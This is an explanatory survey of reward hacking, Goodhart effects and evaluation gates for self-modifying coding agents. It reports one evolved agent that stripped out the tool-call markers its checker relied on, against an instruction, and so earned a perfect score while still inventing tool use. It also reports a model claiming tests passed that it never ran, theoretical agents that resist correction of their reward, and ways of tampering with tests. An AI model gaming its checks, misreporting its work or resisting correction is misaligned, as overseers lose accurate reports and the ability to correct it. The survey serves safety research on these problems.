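The assumption that errors are independent of true benefit is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues concede. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and finds that dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when goal and error both have light tails. But a score can still be a bad proxy from the start. If a test overestimates gains most where they are lowest, true gains can fall as scores rise, even with normally distributed errors.

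### Why proxy and true reward part at a boundary

True reward can also fall without noise. Suppose a coding agent has up to ten hours for a job. Each hour it spends on typical inputs adds 2 points to its test score and 1 point of value for users. Each hour it spends on unusual inputs adds 1 point to the score and 2 points of value. The agent follows the steepest increase in its score, so it spends two hours on typical inputs for every hour on unusual ones.

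| Stage | Hours on typical inputs | Hours on unusual inputs | Test score | Value for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hours in use | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the agent has spare hours, both its score and the benefit to users rise. Once those hours run out, the agent can raise its score only by spending less time on unusual inputs, and users lose more than they gain.

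*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in this space. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, increasing the proxy return from inside the solid also increases the true return at first. Each time the policy reaches a new face, it has to change direction to follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true return.

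In tests on thousands of small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and random environments, true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder in 19.3% of experiments. The proxies were blends of the true reward with a random one, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. Declines were rarer when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time, which requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. The designer stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the full strength of the proxy reward. In the coding example the angle is 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60% of the initial rate. When the hours run out, the rate drops to 32% and training stops, with the value to users at 13.3.

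If the limit on the angle is correct, the rule guarantees that training stops before true reward begins to fall, and it prevented every decline in the experiments. Because it stops training when any true reward within the angle could fall, it can stop while the actual true reward is still rising. If the test score in the example had been exactly what users wanted, they would have lost 3.3 of 20 points by stopping. In the experiments, the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. If the designer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a small number of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements.

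### Proxies that are safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. Increasing the proxy reward can then never decrease the true reward, so a designer would not need a stopping rule.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Its main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains some policy along with every small variation in its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates them all equally.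 The same is true of the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, this proxy is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. It becomes hackable once the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns only 0.9 from the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

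For a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, and it need not match the true reward exactly. This applies to a gate that compares ten versions of an agent. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designer does not have, and every new candidate enlarges the set.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no training process would find. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar definition and proves that the best policy for its corrected reward is no worse than the reference policy. For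 a self-modifying agent, the natural base policy is its current version, so the looser test matches what designers want from a gate on modifications.

### Is hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that any finite evaluation leads an optimised agent to neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

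The main result assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are limited. A parameter $\lambda$, strictly between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' own goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Under these assumptions, the agent puts no more effort into unmeasured qualities than the designers would want, and normally less, so the total value falls short of the ideal.

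Suppose users value correctness and readability equally, the gate measures only correctness, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends 80 on correctness and 20 on readability, for a total value of 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

A shortfall from the ideal is much weaker than a Goodhart failure. If the agent had only 50 units of effort before it improved itself, and split them evenly, the value rose from 10.0 to 13.4, even though the agent now neglects readability. Wang and Huang's proof compares the agent with a perfect one and does not show that optimisation leaves users worse off than before.

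The result depends on some qualities having no weight at all in the evaluation, as well as on the number of dimensions. A single score can weight every quality correctly, and an agent that optimised it would show no distortion. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that one score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but the designers' total value is also a single direction. The condition that some qualities have no weight is plausible for most real tests, but it has to be shown for each one.

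Relaxing the other assumptions weakens the conclusion too:

- If the agent fully shares the designers' goal, $\lambda$ is 0 and the distortion disappears.
- If the evaluation covers everything that matters, as a formal proof might for a narrow program, the argument does not apply. Wang and Huang acknowledge this.
- If effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, the neglect shrinks, though they expect some to remain.
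- If the designer checks two of ten qualities but draws them at random each time, the expected reward covers all ten. This works only for qualities that the designer can name and measure.

A fifth assumption is that each pair of an agent's tools can interact in its own way, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred give 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage drops from 91% to 10%. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows more severe without limit. They cite their main result for the step from falling coverage to growing distortion, but that result establishes only that some distortion exists. Many interactions may hardly matter, and a test of a whole job exercises many of them at once. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will do worse on unmeasured qualities when given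 more tools, which is testable, but they report no experiment.

The discussion so far assumes that the evaluation is fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving the work, and that more capable agents could then leave their designers worse off. They give only a partial argument for this.

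## Agents that change the test they are judged by

An agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better at its job. Suppose a coding agent solves 60 of the 100 tasks in its test. If it deletes 20 of the 40 tasks it fails, it solves 60 of 80, and its score rises from 60% to 75%. *Evaluator tampering* is a change to the test, its inputs or its records that raises the score without improving the ability the test should measure.

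A gate that kept a copy of the original 100 tasks would catch this deletion, because the agent still solves only 60 of them. But it would not catch an agent that leaves the tasks alone and falsifies the log of its results. Forbidding all changes to the test is not a solution either, because an agent that solves all 100 tasks needs harder ones.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could rewrite its own *utility function*, the rule that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and values winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values the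 future:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent values the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its moves, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that the changed version of itself will choose the later moves.

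Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's normal play is worth 0.5 per move, so normal play from the next move on is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. Once the agent's utility function always returns 1, it has no reason to play well, and its moves are worth 0.1 each by its original utility function. The three agents value the change as follows.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting it to 1 | What it does |
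|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each row. Setting its utility function to the maximum is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep collecting its false rewards. An ignorant agent has no incentive to make or avoid this change, so it may damage itself by accident.

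If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. The agent's value for an action includes the value of what its next policy will do. An action that adopts a worse policy therefore has a lower value, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

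The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and what the consequences will be. A realistic agent also protects whatever goal it started with, even a mistaken one, so it will resist if its designers gave it a poor proxy and later want to replace it. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually loses some utility.

The result covers only changes to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

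### Judging plans by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses two distinct problems. An agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that computes the reward, or with the information that program uses as input.

They illustrate the first with a small grid world where the designers want the agent to push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two other squares, one that switches the reward for a rock between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for a diamond. A standard reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

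The repair, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, is to judge a plan by the reward function in force when the agent makes the plan. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward for state $S_t$ under the setting $\Theta_t$ that the reward function has at time $t$. At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the first sum below, and the repaired agent maximises the second:

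$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Changing the reward function later adds nothing directly to the second sum, but it can affect the sum indirectly, because the agent's later actions will follow the later reward function. An agent that takes this into account protects its present reward function. In the grid world, it leaves the two switches alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

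An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to protect or change the function. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

This agent reasons much like the ignorant chess player. Its indifference is dangerous when it could break itself by accident, but useful when someone wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the designer to choose between the two designs, depending on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater worry. Their argument also assumes that the reward function has no other effect on the world. If other people could see it, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

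For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent rule is that the current version's test should score the candidate, so a candidate with a shortened test gains nothing from it. The rule does not help against tampering with the input. In a second grid world, the agent sees only nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view. The reward function counts the fakes, and since nobody has changed the function, judging plans by its current version gives the same wrong reward.

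One proposed solution is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens has the information to work out that they are not real diamonds. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes show whether the agent is making progress on the task.

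Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and do not test them on trained agents. They expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to fail eventually as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known self-rewriting coding agent, which uses benchmark results in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The work shows both how much a simple test can achieve and how an agent can get around one.

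The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files that can only show or overwrite a whole file. The agent's language model stays fixed, so all improvement has to come from the code around it. The system archives every agent it produces that runs and can still edit code, even if the agent scores lower than its parent.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. Every agent can be picked, but high scorers and agents with few offspring have a better chance. The parent analyses its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent.

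Testing is expensive, so weak agents get fewer tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs in Python, each agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on 200 in total. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, an agent that solves over 40% of its first 10 tasks is then tested on a 50-task subset.

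After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A run took about two weeks. The agents learned to view files by line and to replace a single passage of text. They also made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best one. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended its lineage.

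The score rose by 24 points on the Polyglot subset, from 14.0% to 38.0%, and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some drop in the gain is normal when a search picks the highest scorer on a small test, and the full benchmark still includes the tasks that guided the search.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
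|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made no progress on Polyglot and very little on SWE-bench, because one bad change made every later change harder. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is larger than the usual variation between runs.

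To find out whether the gains were specific to one test, they moved the best agents to other models and benchmarks.

| Source of the agent | New setting | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
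| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did well everywhere, which is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to its test. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 16.5 points on that benchmark with o3-mini, but only a little over one point with the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues also describe these results as improvements that generalise across models. A more cautious reading is that most of that agent's changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. However, an agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did carry its gains over to other programming languages.

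### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different goal, to stop a model from claiming to have used tools when it had not. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown a long record of earlier tool calls, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one log, it reported that six database tests had passed, although it had not run them.

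To detect such inventions, the agent's code attached markers to its record of every real tool call. A checking function looked for these markers in the text the model wrote itself, where they could only be imitations. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding inventions and, once none remained, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score, out of 2, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

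In a run of 150 rounds, agent 114 reached the full score of 2.0 after only two modifications to the original. The checking function detected invented tool use by looking for markers in the model's text. The second modification removed the code that recorded these markers and replaced it with a different format, despite an instruction not to change them. The function then found no markers and gave full marks, although the model was still inventing tool use.

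Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the output if the tool had not run. This keeps the false report out of the output but doesn't stop the model from inventing calls. A selection rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have kept agent 114 and discarded this partial repair.

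Agent 114 had tampered with the input to the checking function but not the function itself, so scoring it with the original function would have changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from agents during self-modification. They found that gaming was more frequent without this precaution, though they give no rates. Hiding the function could not prevent the tampering, because the agent's own code produced the function's input.

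Each score also gives an agent some information about a hidden test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

The evidence would have been more reliable if a separate program had recorded the tool calls where the agent could not edit them. Statistical Gödel Machines, which use statistical tests to decide which changes to accept, have a protected verification layer for this purpose. In the experiment, people discovered the trick by examining the code of a suspiciously successful agent. The archive had preserved that agent and the changes that led to it.

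### When the test has to change

If a test never changes, an agent has more time to find the test's weaknesses, and once the agent has mastered it, the test no longer separates good self-modifications from bad ones. But Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures.

One way to separate improvement in the agent from changes in the evaluator is to freeze the incumbent and the candidate, then score both under the old and new evaluators. Suppose the results are as follows:

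| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60 | 72 |
| Candidate | 62 | 74 |

Comparing only the incumbent's old score with the candidate's new one would show a gain of 14 points. The full comparison shows that 12 of these points came from a more lenient evaluator and only 2 from improvement in the agent.

The comparison is less helpful when the evaluators rank the versions differently. If the old evaluator gave the candidate 57 instead of 62, the candidate would be 3 points worse by the old standard and 2 points better by the new one. To find out which ranking is right, the designers need evidence that depends on neither evaluator, such as human judgments or tasks with known answers.

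### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, build such evidence into the search. Their system develops evaluators, such as a code reviewer, alongside the agents that these evaluators judge. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The search runs in *epochs*:

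1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and scores all agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system produces challengers and scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of held-out examples with known answers. For a code reviewer, the anchor contains patches that people have accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. A tie leaves the old one in place.
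4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores earlier agents when it needs them again.

Without the last step, an agent that got an inflated score from a lenient evaluator could stay ranked above better agents scored by a stricter one.

The search ranks agents and evaluators by a cautious estimate of their success rate, so a challenger cannot win on a few lucky verdicts. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the estimate is a low percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$, which describes how plausible each success rate is given the results. At the 5th percentile, 8 successes in 10 attempts give an estimate of about 0.53, and 80 in 100 give about 0.73.

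If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, then picking the highest estimate gives

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta,$$

where $Q$ is the true anchor score. With estimates accurate to 3 points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than its predecessor. As with the sealed audit, the guarantee does not extend to weaknesses that the examples fail to test.

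Iacob and colleagues tested the method on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model. The benchmark's own tests still scored the coder, and the evolving reviewer also assessed its patches. The researchers compared the method with a search whose evaluator never changed. Both searches ran the coder at low reasoning effort, meaning the model reasoned little before acting.

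| Reasoning effort in the final test | Fixed evaluator | Evolving reviewer added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 82.1% | 85.7% |

These are pass rates on held-out tasks that neither search had used. At first the two searches were about equally good at the same cost, but the one with the fixed evaluator then stopped finding better agents while the other continued. On Polyglot, the search with the evolving reviewer had a smaller lead, 71.7% to 69.9%, but it also used fewer tokens. That search both added a reviewer and let it evolve, so the two final scores alone do not show how much of the gain came from changing the evaluator.

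The same approach can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and after the first epoch the system put larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. Iacob and colleagues then tested the agents on teaching the robot to jump, a task the search had not used. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The average score was also higher with obstacles (0.365 versus 0.306), and results varied less.

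It is harder to tell whether agents improve at jobs that have no objective test. For writing scientific papers, the anchor was a set of past decisions to accept or reject papers, so only the reviewers had known answers to match. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers, up from 21.8%. The panel was separate from the reviewer that guided the search, but AI reviewers may share weaknesses, and the higher acceptance rate does not establish that the papers contain better science. The anchor is also imperfect, because the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same submissions.

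Iacob and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in how they report results. Scores from different epochs are comparable only if they use the same anchor. The system can pick an overall winner for coders and reviewers, which have an anchor that stays the same across epochs, but it can pick only the best writer of each epoch because writers have no such anchor.

They also tried to correct reviewers that were too lenient on machine-written papers. After replacing a reviewer, the system kept the AI-generated papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human-written and machine-written papers. But the method treats every kept paper as wrongly accepted, so it also rewards later reviewers for rejecting any good papers among them.

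The agent in a related paper, *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), periodically rewrites a forecaster that predicts test results but does not decide them. The forecaster estimates how a proposed change will affect each task, so that the agent can revise a doubtful change before the resource-intensive test. A new version takes over only if it makes better predictions on results collected after the agent wrote it, so the agent could not have fitted it to them. New versions predicted better than the old ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. A bad forecaster can waste a revision, but it cannot raise the score of a useless change, because every change still has to take the real test.

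### An evaluator built from the instructions

Many everyday tasks have no test. For example, an agent that reorganises a folder of files has to produce the right final arrangement without losing or altering anything else, and writing a program to check one such task can take an expert several hours. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) have language models write the checking program first and then use it to improve the agent.

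The models read the task instruction and generate example outcomes, some correct and some slightly wrong. They write a program that tells these apart, and the system freezes it. The agent's workflow then evolves to pass the program's checks. Afterwards, the system can revise the program and evolve the workflow again.

Li and colleagues tested the generated programs on 30 file-handling tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark with expert-written checks. The programs agreed with the expert checks on all 141 invented outcomes, but this is weak evidence of how they handle new cases, because the system had built them to pass those examples. The programs agreed with the checks on 113 of the 122 outcomes that agents later produced.

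The generated programs were still good enough to guide a search. The number of tasks that passed the expert checks rose from 6 to 18 of 30 with GLM-5.2, the weaker of two models, and from 27 to 30 with Claude. During the GLM-5.2 search, the programs accepted 21 different outcomes, of which three, or one in seven, were wrong. They agreed with the expert checks on 95.3% of that model's outcomes, but most of those outcomes were failures that both kinds of check rejected, which raised the overall agreement.

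To correct the three mistakes, the system compared each wrong outcome with a correct one from the stronger model. It turned the differences into new pairs of examples, one with the fault and one without, and revised the checking program. The revised program had to classify the new examples correctly and classify all the earlier ones as before. It also had to accept the stronger model's outcome and reject every outcome already known to have been wrongly accepted. These revisions removed all three mistakes.

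The method worked less well on databases. Of 21 tasks, 18 got a checking program, and 15 of these agreed with the expert checks often enough for the next stage. The search then enabled the weaker model to solve three tasks that it had failed at first and that the stronger model had solved from the start. On the other 12, neither model produced an outcome that passed the generated program within the experiment's limits.

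No language model in the system saw the experts' verdicts, but Li and colleagues used them to decide which generated programs were reliable enough to use and to find the three wrong acceptances. They also confirmed that the stronger model's outcomes were correct before using them as a guide. Someone without expert checks would have seen 21 accepted outcomes and lacked this way of identifying the three wrong ones. Disagreement between the two models might serve as a warning instead, but Li and colleagues examined this only after the fact and did not run the system with disagreement as the warning.

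## Accepting changes by statistical test

Even a test that the agent cannot tamper with will accept some useless edits, because scores depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent proposes 40 useless edits and each is tested at the 5% significance level, which gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all 40 fail is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87%.

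Many self-modifying systems use a much looser rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, whose prompts a second model repeatedly edited. Every decision was based on the same 40 problems, and 120 fresh problems were used only to check the decisions afterwards. In runs where the agent's answers varied at random and no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on the fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost none even though it also accumulated edits that didn't help.

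PACE replaces the rule with a test based on betting. The gate runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a balance of 1 and bets half its current balance on the candidate for each remaining problem. The balance grows by half when only the candidate is right and shrinks by half when only the incumbent is. The gate accepts the candidate if the balance reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

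An ordinary 5% test is valid only if its sample size is fixed in advance. If someone checks the result after every problem and stops as soon as it looks significant, the chance of a false positive rises above 5%. The betting test is *anytime-valid*, meaning it stays valid however often the result is checked, so the gate can stop testing early when a candidate is clearly better.

In runs where removing a harmful instruction gave a large real gain, the betting gate accepted that edit and no others. Under the looser rule, 30% to 42% of accepted edits didn't help. But the betting gate is insensitive to smaller gains. A candidate needs at least eight wins without a loss to pass, since $1.5^7$ is only 17, so with 40 problems, each used once, the gate cannot accept a measured gain below 20 points. A gate this insensitive would be expected to reject gains due to noise. ZayxShawn ran each condition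 only three to five times. The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so the risk of a false acceptance still builds up over a long run.

### An error budget for the whole run

If the designers know that there will be 40 attempts, they can divide the 5% by 40 and test each at 0.125%. A self-modifying agent may have no such limit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they have since revised, spread a total risk $\delta$ over an unlimited number of attempts. Each attempt has five steps:

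1. Propose. The agent suggests changes and may try them out on development tasks.
2. Freeze. The system selects a candidate and fixes both versions, the scoring rule, the way it will draw test tasks and the test itself.
3. Reserve. It records a share $\alpha_k$ of the error budget for attempt $k$ before it sees any results.
4. Test. Both versions attempt the same newly drawn tasks.
5. Decide. The candidate replaces the incumbent if it passes the test at level $\alpha_k$. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The share is spent either way.

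One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the tenth gets 0.045%. Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the sum telescopes and never exceeds 5%.

The theorem has two conditions. Given everything that happened before attempt $k$, a useless candidate must have at most an $\alpha_k$ chance of passing, and the shares must add up to at most $\delta$. Then the chance that the system ever makes a false acceptance is at most $\delta$. The proof adds up the risks:

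$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_k P(\text{candidate } k \text{ is useless and passes}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This is true even if the events influence one another, as they do here, because each accepted change affects later proposals. If the measure stays the same throughout, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement and that the agent's true score on that measure never falls.

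Wu and colleagues don't claim that their statistics are new. They point out that in 2021 Feng and co-workers studied repeated approval of changes to medical software, with a similar guarantee over an unlimited run.

The theorem also requires that the agent cannot change certain parts of the system, including the evaluator, the access to test data, the code of the statistical test and the record of the budget already spent. If an agent could reset that record before each attempt, it would test every edit at 2.5%, and 40 useless edits would again have a 64% chance of producing a false acceptance. An accidental restart that reset the record would have the same effect.

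The system must also test exactly what it plans to adopt. A new training procedure can produce one good model by chance, so testing that model does not show that the procedure will produce good models in future. The system has to run the procedure several times and compare the results with those of the old procedure.

### What the gate prevented in experiments

Wu and colleagues used a task where they knew the true value of every change, so they could check false acceptances exactly. The task was a program that approximates the area under a curve by cutting it into slices. The program could use any of seven slice counts, and its score was the share of 36 curves on which its error stayed within a set tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, the system proposed a different slice count. "Screening only" accepted any change that did better on eight paired trials, and the other gates also required a larger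 test. The results are averages over 2,000 runs for each tolerance.

| Tolerance | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate test at 5% for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Rejects everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
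| 0.0001 | Separate test at 5% for each change | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Rejects everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone accepted a harmful change in about three out of four runs, yet it finished only two points behind the full method, probably because later improvements repaired most of the damage. The full method used about nine times as many trials to gain those two points. Separate 5% tests did just as well as the full method with fewer trials. At the stricter tolerance, there were no false acceptances to prevent.

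The shared budget did reduce errors in a second simulation, in which changes had random good, bad or zero effects. Separate tests led to a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the budget lowered this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, so a designer worried mainly about harm would have gained very little from it. The budget also rejected more good changes. The average number accepted per run fell from 5.4 to 5.0 when the larger improvements were 0.25 on the simulation's scale, and from 1.3 to 0.3 when they were 0.10.

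Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The gate accepted the first candidate, which had been trained further at a lower learning rate. Out of 25,000 draws, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941, and the reverse happened on 954. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the gate rejected it because it won only 401 draws and lost 405. On separate images, it was 0.04 points better than the incumbent. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

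### The price of confirming a small gain

Small gains need large tests. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is always sufficient for a simple version of the test. If the true gain is $\mu$, the test detects it with probability at least $1-\beta$ when

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 2 points and an 80% chance of detecting it, $\mu = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$. At the first attempt $\alpha_1 = 0.025$, and the formula gives

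$$\frac{2}{0.0004}\,(1.92 + 1.27)^2 \approx 51{,}000.$$

At the tenth attempt, where $\alpha_{10} = 0.00045$, the formula gives about 82,000 observations. Because $\mu$ is squared, the size of the gain matters much more than the attempt number. Detecting a gain of 10 points takes only about 2,000 observations at the first attempt and 3,300 at the tenth.

The formula is loose because it allows for the widest possible variation in results. Two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks, so a test that counts only their disagreements can detect the same gain with fewer pairs. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 pairs at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth, by the usual normal approximation. In the second attempt with the image classifier, the two versions disagreed on only 806 of 25,000 draws. The exact test used there would have accepted a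 measured gain of about 0.3 points, while the simple test behind the formula would have required almost 2.

Even so, most self-modifying systems can run far fewer than 2,000 pairs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on 200 coding tasks. With that many tasks and the same 10% rate of disagreement, a first attempt has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 6 points or more.

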